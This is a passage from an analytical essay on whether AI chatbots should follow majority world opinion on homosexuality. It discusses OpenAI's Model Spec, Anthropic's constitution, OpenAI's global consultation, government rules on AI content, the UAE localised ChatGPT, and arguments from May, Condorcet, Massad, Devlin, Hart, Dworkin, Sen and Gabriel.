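The rule against helping with illegal behaviour causes more trouble. A same-sex couple in Niger who ask for help planning their wedding are asking for help with a crime, so a model that read the rule literally would refuse. OpenAI said in 2025 that root rules exist partly to stop models from breaking the law, and Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 text puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". Refusing might be safer for the couple, provided the model also tells them about the law and the penalty. OpenAI promises users of its own consumer products easy access to safety-critical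 information, which surely includes a warning about a prison term of at least five years.

The list of protected groups names gender and sexual orientation and ends in "etc.", so it covers transgender people by implication. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model writes, on request, that conversion therapy for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. In another, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person, meaning to refer to them as the wrong gender, to stop a nuclear war. The correct reply in the example is yes. Neither example settles whether a trans woman is a woman. The default of balance suggests that ChatGPT should explain the disagreement. A model that followed the world majority would have to do roughly the same, though for lack of data rather than on principle.

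Since December 2025, OpenAI has had separate rules for how its models respond to teenagers. When there are credible signs of risk, the model should encourage a teenager to involve "parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals". This is sound advice for most 15-year-olds in distress. But a gay boy whose father has threatened to throw out a gay son could lose his home if the model encourages him to talk to his father rather than another trusted adult.

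The October 2026 revision added a default that the model should follow "relevant social and professional norms" as part of acting with care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This most likely refers to good manners and professional standards in the model's work. But the social norm in Lagos is that homosexuality is wrong, so a developer who wanted norms that vary by country could cite this phrase in support.

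### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgement than on ranked rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, and describes Claude in words normally used for people, such as "wisdom", because Claude learned from human writing. According to Anthropic, Claude also uses the constitution to produce training material for later models. A sentence in it can therefore affect answers in ways that nobody outside the company can trace.

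On contested moral and political questions, the January 2026 text compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, all of whom serve people on both sides of deep divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer its opinion on divisive issues, and it may decline to give one even when asked. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly. So a user who asks whether homosexuality is wrong should get the main religious and secular arguments, while one who asks whether conversion therapy works should get the medical evidence.

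Anthropic also wants Claude to act, where it can, in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept. This standard differs from majority rule. A majority of 57% does not justify Claude calling homosexuality wrong, because the other 43% could reasonably object, and the same reasoning counts against saying flatly that it is fine. The standard favours a compromise that describes both views and asks for respect towards gay people. It works less well when people reject the compromise. Many of the 96% of Nigerians who call homosexuality unacceptable may think that treating it as an open question is already a concession, and a gay reader may think so too, for the opposite reason.

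The constitution also bars companies that build on Claude from using it to discriminate illegally against their users on the basis of protected characteristics. This covers only illegal discrimination, and many countries have no law against discrimination by sexual orientation. Some of them punish gay people instead. When asked whether same-sex acts should be a crime, Claude has to weigh values such as equal treatment, individual freedom and respect for the law. No single sentence in the constitution determines the answer, so Claude's answers are harder to trace than ChatGPT's.

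Readers of the constitution can find out what Claude's norms are supposed to be this year, but not who would have to agree to change them. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, accepts that it is too early to make amendments difficult, but points out that Anthropic doesn't address who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them.

### OpenAI's attempt to ask the world

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the nearest thing to a global consultation on a major model's norms. For this experiment, the company recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

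Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible replies to each. A model wrote three of the replies to represent different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the replies, explained their rankings and scored the replies against lists of criteria, to which they could add their own.

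OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for OpenAI's rules than it looks. OpenAI selected the prompts and a model wrote the replies, so participants could choose only among positions the model had included. OpenAI also concedes that the ranking model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. An average over many subjects can also hide sharp disagreement on one of them.

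OpenAI turned the rankings into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model searched the disagreements for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals and made the final decisions. They adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside "based on principle or feasibility". The higher a rule ranked, the less likely they were to change it. They didn't ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

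OpenAI was cautious where it thought participants would miss a wider risk because they judged one reply at a time. Its examples are erotica, where participants did not have to consider children's safety, and political persuasion aimed at particular groups.

The published account doesn't list homosexuality or gender identity among the main areas of disagreement, but the consultation may have led to the Spec's example about conversion therapy. Criticism of pseudoscience was a point of disagreement, and according to the release notes, the September 2025 edition included improvements based on the consultation. By October the Spec contained the example, with a note that models can criticise pseudo-scientific practices. This timing is consistent with a connection but doesn't prove one.

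The exercise is a poor way to find majority-weighted norms. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has 4% of the world's people. A sample of 1,000 people in proportion to population would include around 180 Indians, 35 Indonesians and 29 Nigerians. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in a typical country. People who read English and sign up for online research are also likely to be younger and better educated than their compatriots, and so more accepting of homosexuality.

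OpenAI presents the work as a first step and acknowledges most of these limits. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone" for later. Homosexuality is one of the clearest examples of such a divide. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with different values, which would lead towards norms that vary between groups rather than a single world answer.

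### What governments ask for

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, and lists "transgenderism", critical race theory and unconscious bias among the concepts it opposes. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these two principles, truthfulness and neutrality, into their contracts for language models and to ask sellers for documentation.

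The order covers only what the government buys, but a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for both federal buyers and the public than to maintain two. Defenders of the order can argue that taxpayers shouldn't fund a tool that presents one side of an unresolved dispute as fact. Critics can reply that the order isn't neutral, because it names only one side's ideas as dogma. Read literally, the order would rule out a developer's built-in "no" to "Is a trans woman a woman?" as much as a built-in "yes", since both are judgements on a disputed question, but a balanced answer would probably comply.

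The order also shows how easy it is to overestimate a government's influence on a model's answers. It complains about a model that wouldn't misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and OpenAI's Spec has an example with nearly the same question and the answer the White House would want. But the question had been circulating since early 2024, when critics used it to mock Google's Gemini, so OpenAI had reasons besides government pressure to address it.

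Russia goes much further. Since December 2022 it has banned "propaganda" of non-traditional sexual relations to people of any age, and in November 2023 its Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist. A chatbot in Russia that said there was nothing wrong with homosexuality could expose its operator to prosecution, whereas one that condemned it would not. Most Russians also disapprove of homosexuality, so the law matches majority opinion, but it suppresses the minority view that a survey would record.

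China's rules are vaguer. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also require steps against discrimination on several grounds, including ethnicity, belief and sex, but sexual orientation isn't listed. The measures don't specify how a chatbot should answer questions about homosexuality, which is legal in China. Developers have to guess what officials would object to, and it is safer to say little. An evasive answer from a Chinese chatbot could therefore result from an explicit order, the company's caution or something else.

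### The ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's work with G42 is the best-documented case of a national version of a leading chatbot. Albergotti reported the work on 6 February 2026, the same day OpenAI published its statement on localisation.

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. The investment doesn't prove influence over content, but it gives OpenAI a reason to keep G42 happy, so it is relevant when tracing an answer from the Emirati version.

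Training a new model for each country would cost too much, so OpenAI trains the existing one further, for example to improve how it handles the local Arabic dialect. Albergotti points out that this makes restrictions hard to enforce, because models are somewhat unpredictable and users find ways around their limits. A version instructed to avoid gay rights might still discuss them if someone phrased the question cleverly.

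OpenAI's strongest promises cover the global ChatGPT, not the version for the government. OpenAI says that localisation in consumer products can't override the binding rules of the Model Spec. A notice about a legal omission must state what type of information is missing and why, and the reply must identify anything that was added. But the protection covers only rules above the level of a guideline, and in the October 2025 text "No topic is off limits" was a guideline. A localised ChatGPT that hid relevant facts about gay rights would break OpenAI's rule against misleading people, but one that politely refused to discuss the subject might not break any protected rule.

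The government version has weaker safeguards. The red lines against persecution, mass surveillance and "targeted or scaled exclusion" apply to every deployment, so officials couldn't use it to hunt for gay residents without violating OpenAI's terms. But the promises about objectivity and marking omissions concern products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages organisations that use its models in other ways to follow the same principles, though it doesn't require them to. If the government version repeated the monarchy's position on homosexuality to a civil servant without a notice, that might not breach anything OpenAI has published.

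The wording of a notice also matters. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, ChatGPT tells a user who asked about gay rights that the request violates the law. A frightened 19-year-old would take this as a warning that he had just committed an offence. OpenAI's statement describes a milder note that the reply leaves out certain information for legal reasons. From that, he would learn only that there is more to know and that he will have to look for it elsewhere.

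The visible changes since February have concerned where models run rather than the content of their answers. *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that copies software companies' announcements, includes OpenAI notes from October and November 2026 that mention "UAE inference residency". Inference is the computation that produces a model's answers, so some organisations can evidently now have that computation done inside the UAE. The restriction applies to the location of the computation, regardless of where the user is. OpenAI's notes don't connect it with any change in the models' answers.

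The arrangement could still affect an audit. GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from October, does not support it, and OpenAI is letting the organisations involved keep an older model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Elsewhere, OpenAI is about to withdraw that model from ChatGPT's work and coding products. An auditor who compared answers from offices in Abu Dhabi and London might find differences and blame Emirati censorship, when the two offices were using different models.

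The UAE is unlikely to be the last such case. OpenAI aims for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase of its OpenAI for Countries programme. These may not all involve a national chatbot, but once OpenAI has accepted a government's terms, it will find it hard to refuse the same terms to other governments.

### Following a public or following its government

A version that adopts a government's line may differ from one that adopts the public's view, even in a democracy. A South African version would support same-sex marriage if it followed the law and oppose it if it followed the public. In Japan it would be the other way round.

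A majority is harder to define in the UAE, because around nine in ten residents are foreign nationals. A majority of residents would consist largely of Indians, Pakistanis, Bangladeshis and Filipinos, while a majority of citizens would leave out most of the country's chatbot users. Neither group decides what a chatbot says if it follows the monarchy's political line. A developer that wants to claim a version reflects a country's people needs a representative survey of them, published with the rules it led to, even though an official may sincerely believe that his government speaks for national values. The survey would not settle whether the majority has the moral authority to set the answer.

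There are still serious arguments for national versions. Very few countries can build a leading model themselves, as OpenAI notes, and the rest have reason to resent norms that a few hundred people in San Francisco wrote for them. A school in Tallinn needs the Estonian curriculum, and a clinic in Abu Dhabi needs Gulf Arabic. If a company breaks local law, it may lose access to the country, and everyone there would lose a useful tool because of a few forbidden subjects. A gay man in Dubai is arguably better off with a version of ChatGPT that displays a notice when it withholds something than with no access to ChatGPT. The replacement could be a state-run chatbot that gives no such notice.

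But the people with the most to lose have no part in the negotiations. Governments ask for the changes, companies agree to them, and a gay teenager finds out when the model doesn't answer a question about his life. Companies that fear fines also tend to restrict more than the law requires. Once a developer has built a way to withhold a subject in one country, it can no longer tell other governments that doing so is technically impossible.

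Albergotti expects some users in strict countries to turn to open models, which anyone can download and run without the company's restrictions. He notes that these models are getting small enough to run on a smartphone. This weakens censorship, but switching to an open model is easier for a software engineer than for a villager who uses whatever chatbot came with the phone.

The case for a national version of a model depends mostly on what it changes. Changes to language and curriculum are easy to justify. Withholding information because the law demands it is harder to justify, and is honest only if users are told. Quietly replacing a balanced answer on homosexuality with the government's view is the hardest to defend, since users can't tell that anyone has interfered. OpenAI has ruled this out for the consumer version of ChatGPT. It could address most of the remaining problem by making the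 same promise for versions it builds for governments, and by publishing which subjects it restricts in each country and under which law.

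## Judging whether the majority should decide

An estimated 57% of the world's people call homosexuality morally unacceptable, but a developer who accepts that figure still has to decide whether a chatbot should adopt their view. The arguments for doing so are mostly about fairness and have little to do with homosexuality. Some of the arguments against it are also arguments against letting Western companies decide.

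### Giving everyone an equal say

A model that gives everybody the same answer has to follow somebody's view. If no expert can settle a moral question, counting each person once is appealing because it treats nobody as more entitled to an opinion than anyone else. If developers choose the model's norms, a policy employee in San Francisco has some influence over what a chatbot tells people about homosexuality, while a market trader in Lagos has none.

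A 1952 proof by the American mathematician Kenneth May gives this idea some support. May showed that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A developer who rejects majority rule for a choice between "it is wrong" and "it isn't wrong" must therefore give some people extra weight, favour one answer in advance, or ignore some changes of mind. But the proof doesn't cover who picks the two options, and "not a moral issue" is a third possible answer.

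Another argument is that majorities tend to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a larger group is more reliable than that of a smaller one. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right, their majority is right about 84% of the time, and with millions of voters it is almost certain to be right. But if each has only a 45% chance, the majority of the 101 is right just 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Condorcet's result therefore gives no reason to trust the majority to anyone who doubts that most people are right about homosexuality. People also don't judge the question independently, because they learn their views from the same parents, clergy, schools and governments.

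The complaint about Western companies is harder to dismiss. *It's time to teach AI* (2026), an editorial in the Emirati newspaper The National, objects that much of the world's information passes through English and "western cultural assumptions". A chatbot that tells a woman in Jakarta there is nothing wrong with homosexuality contradicts what most people in her country believe, and she had no vote on its rules. Swedes would probably object if an Indonesian company's chatbot taught their children that homosexuality is a sin, even if the company had thought about it carefully.

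This is a good argument for giving people a say in a model's norms, but a weaker one for making the model repeat their opinions. Someone can believe that homosexuality is wrong and still want an American company's chatbot to take no position on it. Pew, ILGA and Ipsos asked people what they think of homosexuality or of laws about it, not what they want a chatbot to tell other people. If the world voted on what a chatbot should say, a majority might choose a neutral answer.

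### Exported categories

Joseph Massad, a scholar of Arab intellectual history at Columbia University, made a more radical complaint. His 2002 article *Re-Orienting Desire* argued that the gay movement had taken on a "missionary role" by spreading gay rights around the world in the language of American human rights campaigns. He called the organisations involved, and the ideas behind them, the Gay International. The article specifically named ILGA, which later ran the surveys on criminal punishment, and the organisation now called Outright International.

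Massad argues that many Arab men who had sex with men did not think this made them a distinct type of person. In his account, Western campaigners then described these men as gay people in need of liberation. Once the behaviour had become a public identity, governments and religious leaders could attack it, and men who had never asked for a campaign became its victims. A review of his later book *Desiring Arabs* (MERIP, 2007) summarises its central claim as being that this activism "actually constructs" homosexuality in the societies where activists say they have found it.

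If he is right, a chatbot could do harm with a reply meant to be supportive. When a young man in Cairo writes about his feelings for a friend, it might tell him he may be gay, a label he didn't ask for, and offer tips on coming out that are dangerous to follow.

Massad's argument doesn't support following the majority, however. Pew's question also relies on "homosexuality" being a single thing that people everywhere can judge. If the category is largely an import, the Egyptians who told Pew it was unacceptable were judging an imported idea, and their answers are weaker evidence of how they regard the men around them.

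Other writers on the region have objected strongly. Schmitt (2003), in *Gay Rights versus Human Rights*, complained that Massad distorted the work of scholars who themselves rejected the belief that gay people everywhere are waiting for American organisations to free them. *Arab sexualities*, a review in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, accuses him of idealising the older sexual culture and of dismissing lesbian and gay life in the Arab world as fabrication or mimicry. In Lebanon, according to *Desiring Arabs, Desiring Legitimacy*, groups that organised around LGBT identity blamed Massad for undermining Arab homosexuals' right to call themselves homosexual. Queer feminist groups there were divided over him.

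The Lebanese objection is the most damaging. A man in Beirut who calls himself gay has as much right to the word as a man in New York, wherever it came from. Massad's warning about labels still partly applies to people who don't use them, and a chatbot can respect both groups by using the words each user chooses.

### The laws that came with colonial rule

Politicians often make a cruder version of Massad's complaint. As Zimbabwe's leader, Robert Mugabe called gay people "un-African", and in 2004 Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, said the same of homosexual practice. Human Rights Watch's *This Alien Legacy* argues instead that the law against homosexuality was imported.

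In 1860 British officials put Section 377 into the Indian Penal Code, punishing "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life in prison. They consulted no Indians, and they acted partly because they thought local cultures were too lenient about sex. Colonial administrators then copied the section, or a later version from Queensland in Australia, into the laws of colonies across Asia, Africa and the Pacific. In 2003 India's government nevertheless defended Section 377 in court by arguing that it had responded to "the values and mores of the time in the Indian society".

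*British Colonialism and the Criminalization of Homosexuality* (Han and O'Mahoney, 2014) tested this history against data from 185 countries. Almost 70% of those with a legal system of British origin still criminalised homosexual conduct in 2010, compared with about 24% of the others. The difference remained large when the analysis accounted for religion, wealth, inequality and democracy.

They found no good evidence that British rule also made these laws harder to repeal. Former British colonies that repealed theirs did so an average of about 75 years after independence, compared with 94 for former Spanish colonies and 29 for former French ones. But these averages leave out every country that still had its law, which in one data set meant all but three of the former British colonies. The comparison can't rule out a lasting British effect.

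Outright International's *Global Map*, last updated in January 2026, finds colonial origins or influences in the laws of 48 of the 65 countries that criminalise same-sex acts. It lists the laws of Iran, Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso, among others, as local. "Influences" is a broad term, since the 48 include Uganda, whose own parliament wrote the harsh act of 2023. Han and O'Mahoney point out that Algeria, Cameroon and Mauritania passed their laws after independence from France.

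Colonialism may have shaped opinion as well as law. Ananyev and Poyker (2021), in *Christian Missions and Anti-Gay Attitudes in Africa*, combined Afrobarometer interviews in 33 countries with maps of historical mission stations. People who lived 100 kilometres closer to a mission site were 1.3 percentage points more likely to object to gay neighbours. The effect appeared only among Christians, which suggests it came from conversion rather than the missions' schools or clinics. Anthropologists have recorded same-sex practices in at least 56 African ethnic groups before colonial rule, and the missions had not settled closer to, or further from, the groups that accepted these practices.

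The missions' effect is real but modest. About 64% of the people in the study objected to gay neighbours, and the share would be only six or seven percentage points lower in a village 500 kilometres further from a mission. Muslims and followers of traditional religions also objected, and the missions can't explain their objections.

This history refutes the claim that these laws express an ancient national morality. It also shows that Western influence first encouraged punishment and later acceptance. But it does not show that present-day opinion in Nigeria or Kenya is any less genuine. Missionaries brought Christianity to both Nigeria and Italy, and Nigerian Christians hold their faith as sincerely as Italians do. If a foreign origin discredited a belief, it would also discredit an Indian's belief in parliamentary democracy. A reply to someone who thinks homosexuality is wrong has to address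 the belief itself, whatever its origin.

### Devlin, Hart and the enforcement of morality

In the 1950s, an official committee in Britain asked whether the law should enforce the majority's view of homosexuality. The committee's Wolfenden report, published in 1957, recommended decriminalising sex between consenting men in private. It argued that the law should protect people from harm, offence and exploitation but should not intervene "in the private life of citizens".

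Patrick Devlin, an English judge, disagreed with that reasoning in a 1959 lecture. He argued that shared ideas about how to live hold a society together, as its government does, so society may use the law to protect its morality just as it uses the law against treason. He said lawmakers should identify that morality by asking what an ordinary reasonable person, such as a juror, believes after discussion. But he thought the law should respect privacy where it could, and should punish a practice only if it aroused real condemnation, not just majority disapproval. He later publicly supported the Wolfenden reform.

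H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, replied that Devlin had no evidence that private homosexuality endangers society. Hart argued that people can go on living together as a society after their sexual morals change. Any change would destroy a society defined by one exact set of morals, but only by definition, so that kind of destruction is no cause for worry. Hart also distinguished the morality a group accepts from the principles by which anyone can criticise it. He argued that democracy gives the majority power but doesn't make what it does with that power right, and that punishing private acts because other people are upset to know about them amounts to punishing people because others object to how they live.

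Britain has since provided a rough test. England and Wales decriminalised sex between men in 1967, and public disapproval fell sharply a few decades later. Disapproval of some other conduct held steady or grew. *A liberalisation in attitudes?* (Clery, 2023) reports that 58% called extramarital sex always wrong in 1983 and 57% did in 2022. King's College London found that the share of Britons who rated cheating on taxes as justifiable fell from 7% in 1981 to 1% in 2022. A follower of Devlin could answer that views on divorce, abortion and casual sex all loosened over the same period and that fewer people now marry. Those changes are real, but a follower of Devlin would still need to show that accepting gay people caused them, or that they amount to the breakdown Devlin feared.

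Hart and Devlin were debating criminal law, and a chatbot that calls homosexuality wrong doesn't imprison anyone. Hart's argument is strong against a model that defends criminalisation or helps someone report a neighbour, and weaker against one that only states an opinion, as a newspaper might. But Devlin's argument doesn't support following a world majority either. Nigerians and Swedes don't share a morality that a single answer could protect, so his reasoning points towards norms that vary by country.

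### Wishes about how other people live

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, thought that ordinary vote counting can be unfair. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he separated personal preferences, which are about a person's own life, from external preferences, which are about how other people live or what they get. If a town votes on whether to allow a gay bar, a resident who wants to go there has a personal preference, while one who wants to keep others from going has an external preference.

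| Residents | Reason | Preference | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Would go there | Personal | For |
| 5 | Live next door and expect noise | Personal | Against |
| 25 | Would never go but think gay people should have a bar | External | For |
| 60 | Would never go or hear it but think homosexuality is wrong | External | Against |

The bar loses 65 to 35 if every vote counts, but wins 10 to 5 if only personal preferences count. Dworkin argued that counting every vote gives less weight to what the 10 want because the 60 think less of them or of how they live. Counting every vote is appealing because it treats everyone as equals, but here it lets the result depend on the view that some people's way of life deserves less.

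Hart objected in 1979 that counting the 25 supporters counts each of them once, rather than counting the 10 gay residents twice, and that ignoring the supporters looks like a failure to treat them as equals. Dworkin's filter removes generous wishes along with hostile ones. A mother who votes for the bar because she wants her gay son to be happy has an external preference, so the filter discards her vote too.

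The two types of preference are also hard to separate. A man may say he doesn't want to walk past two men kissing. That preference is about his own life, but he has it only because of what he thinks of them. Dworkin accepted that nobody could sort real votes reliably, so he proposed giving people rights that take certain decisions away from the vote.

Under Dworkin's distinction, a user's preference about what a chatbot tells them is personal, while their preference about what it tells other people is external. Ignoring external preferences would give each user whatever answer they liked. This would protect a gay teenager from his neighbours' judgement, but a frightened one who already believed he was wicked might get an answer that confirmed this. Dworkin's argument works better as a reason not to let the majority's disapproval decide what help gay users can get.

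### Sen's proof about liberty

In 1970 the Indian economist Amartya Sen proved that even complete agreement can conflict with personal liberty. A developer who requires much wider agreement before the model follows the public may therefore still fail to protect individuals.

He showed that no rule for turning people's rankings of options into a collective choice can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work whatever people's rankings are. If everybody prefers one option to another, the rule must rank it higher. And at least two people must each have the final say over at least one choice, such as what to read in bed.

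Sen's example involved two men and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that British prosecutors had tried to suppress in 1960. One man is a prude, and the other enjoys shocking him.

| Ranking | The prude | The other man |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Middle | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
| Worst | The other man reads it | Nobody reads it |

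The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself. That is his own business, so "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it". The other man would rather read it than leave it unread, so "the other man reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men would rather the prude read it than have the other man read it, because the prude wants to keep it from someone who would enjoy it and the other man thinks it would do the prude good. So "the prude reads it" beats "the other man reads it", and every option loses to another.

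The general proof has the same structure. There are four options, w, x, y and z. Anna has the final say between x and y, and Ben has it between z and w. Anna ranks the options w, x, y, z, and Ben ranks them y, z, w, x. Anna's liberty puts x above y, and Ben's puts z above w. Both prefer w to x and y to z. So x beats y, y beats z, z beats w and w beats x, which is a circle. Similar rankings produce a circle when the two people's pairs have one option in common. If both have the final say over the same pair, their choices contradict each other whenever they disagree.

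Majority rule, a two-thirds rule and a rule that acts only when everybody agrees all follow every unanimous preference, so none of them can guarantee even this small amount of liberty. The problem comes from counting each man's wishes about what the other reads, which Dworkin calls external preferences.

Sen suggested that people who respect one another's rights may not want all of their preferences to count. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, proposed that rights should first rule out some options, so that society chooses only among the rest. A developer could similarly have a model help a man write a love letter to his boyfriend, whatever the surveys found, and still let public opinion influence how the model describes the moral debate. But Sen's theorem doesn't determine which matters belong to the individual, and someone who believes that homosexuality harms the whole community will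 deny that the letter is a private matter.

### Rights that limit majorities

Human-rights law draws such a line. Nicholas Toonen, a gay campaigner in the Australian state of Tasmania, complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee about state laws that made sex between men a crime. The committee is a group of independent experts who monitor a treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Tasmania argued that its laws protected public health and morals.

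In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the committee found that the laws violated the right to privacy. It rejected the idea that moral questions are purely a domestic matter, because a government could then shield almost any intrusion from review by calling it a moral question. It also read the treaty's ban on discrimination based on "sex" as covering sexual orientation. That same year, the Australian parliament passed a law to override Tasmania's laws, and Tasmania repealed them in 1997.

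The case was easy in some respects. Tasmania was not enforcing its laws, every other Australian state had repealed similar ones, and the national government agreed that Tasmania's laws interfered with privacy. The committee also observed that Tasmanians had reached no consensus for keeping them, so it didn't have to overrule a large and determined majority.

India's Supreme Court addressed majority opinion more directly. In 2013 it upheld Section 377, remarking that LGBT people were a "minuscule fraction" of the population. In *Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India* (2018), five judges unanimously reversed that decision and ruled that the section could no longer be used to criminalize consensual sex between adults in private. They distinguished popular morality from constitutional morality, meaning the commitment to liberty, equality and dignity in India's constitution. They held that judges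 must follow the constitution when the two conflict, and that a group's rights don't depend on its size.

Most Indians disapproved of homosexuality, but that ruling may not have gone against what they wanted the law to do, since surveys there had found that far fewer people supported punishing homosexuality than disapproved of it.

Neither case would settle what a chatbot should call right or wrong. Human-rights treaties bind governments, and the UN's 2011 principles asking companies to respect human rights are voluntary. The same treaties protect a preacher's freedom to call homosexuality a sin. The treaties give a developer good reason not to build a model that helps people persecute others, but they don't require the model to approve of homosexuality.

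Critics deny that this body of law is neutral. The covenant dates from 1966 and never mentions sexual orientation, and many of the governments that ratified it punished homosexuality at the time. Unelected experts later interpreted it as protecting sexual orientation. When Singapore debated its colonial-era law in 2007, a petition defended it as "a reflection of the sentiments of the majority". To people who hold that view, a foreign committee that overrules them is no different from a Western technology company that does the same. Massad would add that the language of rights brings Western identities with it.

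Defenders reply that non-Western countries have chosen these protections for themselves. Human Rights Watch cites Ecuador, Fiji and South Africa, which wrote equality for gay people into their constitutions, and quotes Nelson Mandela rejecting the claim that homosexuality is un-African. The judges in the Johar case were Indians applying the Indian constitution to a British colonial law. The right to privacy would also protect other groups, such as a Pentecostal prayer group in a country where most people wanted it gone.

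The critics are correct that rights involve a moral judgement, but so does majority rule. The best argument for majority rule is that every person has equal standing, a principle that isn't established by a vote. Anyone who uses that principle to demand a say for the trader in Lagos will find it hard to explain why it doesn't also protect the trader's gay brother.

### What earlier majorities would have told people

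A model that followed the majority would have given very different answers within one lifetime. The British Social Attitudes survey has asked since 1983 whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. The percentages below come from Clery.

| Year | "Not wrong at all" | What a majority of Britons would have had a model say |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 17% | On the edge of "always wrong", at 50% |
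| 1987 | 11% | "Always wrong" |
| 2012 | 47% | No majority for any answer |
| 2013 | 57% | "Not wrong at all" |
| 2021 | 72% | "Not wrong at all" |
| 2022 | 67% | "Not wrong at all" |

Autostraddle's *Survey Says* reports that 64% of Britons called same-sex relations "always wrong" in 1987. Adding "mostly wrong" brings the total to 74%, according to Church Times' *Rise in acceptance of same-sex relationships*. A 15-year-old boy who asked a majority-weighted model about himself that year would have read that sex with another man is always wrong. At 41, he would have read the opposite from the same model. On the justifiability scale, the share of Britons calling homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 33% in 2009 and 66% in 2022.

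American opinion changed later and by a smaller amount. In the General Social Survey, 11% of Americans called same-sex relations "not wrong at all" in 1973, 13% did in 1990 and 49% did in 2014. On the justifiability scale, the United States had reached 44% by 2017, well behind Canada and Australia. When Gallup first asked in 1977 whether gay relations between consenting adults should be legal, Americans split 43% to 43%. By 1986, 57% said they should not be legal and 32% said they should. A model that followed the American majority in 1986 would have defended laws criminalizing gay relations, which the Supreme Court upheld that year.

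Much of the change in Britain came from people changing their minds, not only from younger generations replacing older ones. Among Britons born in the 1960s, 18% saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations in 1983 and 73% did in 2022. That shift gives people who hold today's majority view, in Britain as well as in Nigeria, a reason to be somewhat modest about it.

A model that followed the majority could also slow such changes. Clery suggests that public debate and law influence attitudes to homosexuality, and points to the AIDS crisis, Section 28 (a 1988 law against "promoting" homosexuality) and the same-sex marriage act of 2013. Section 28 can't explain the fall in acceptance, because acceptance had already reached its low point by 1987. But acceptance rose ten points around the time of the marriage act. If public messages can move opinion that much, a chatbot that tells millions of people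 homosexuality is wrong may help preserve the majority it is supposed to measure.

None of this proves that the change was progress, because an opinion isn't better just for being later. The British public was less accepting of homosexuality in 1987 than in 1983, and opinion on transgender people has recently become less accepting too. The share of Britons who thought that people should be able to change the sex on their birth certificate fell from 53% in 2019 to 30% in 2022. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who call gay relations morally acceptable fell from a peak of 71% in 2022 to 62% by May 2026.

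A religious conservative can also read the British figures as evidence of a country losing its faith. The share of Britons with no religion rose from 31% to 50% over the same four decades, and religious people are still much less likely to accept same-sex relations. Anyone who calls the change progress needs a reason other than that the new opinion is more recent. One could argue that the newer opinion comes from knowing gay people, while the older one owed a lot to fear and ignorance. That may well be true, but which influences to trust is a moral question that can't be answered with survey data.

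A developer could keep a majority-following model current by updating it every year, but its answers would then have condemned homosexuality in 1987 and approved of it in 2013 with equal confidence. If the model had instead reported what people thought and how that had changed, its answers would not have had to reverse.

### Gabriel's search for shared principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into a machine. He discussed three ways of finding such principles.

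One approach is to combine people's views by voting or another method of social choice. Majority-weighted norms are an example. This approach faces Sen's problem and the difficulty of choosing an aggregation rule.

Another method, from the American philosopher John Rawls, has people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be either a pastor in Lagos or a gay man in the pastor's congregation would have reason to want a chatbot that was honest with both and helped neither to harm the other. Gabriel and colleagues later tested the method on about 2,500 people. Those who chose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing their own position in a group were more likely to have it help the worst-off.

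The veil of ignorance experiments involved people who were better or worse placed at a task, and that kind of position is easier to imagine away than a religion. A pastor who believes homosexuality puts a man's soul at risk would want gay men to be warned, even if he were one of them. If the veil hides that belief from him, it removes what he and others disagree about, but if he keeps the belief, he may choose the same answer as before.

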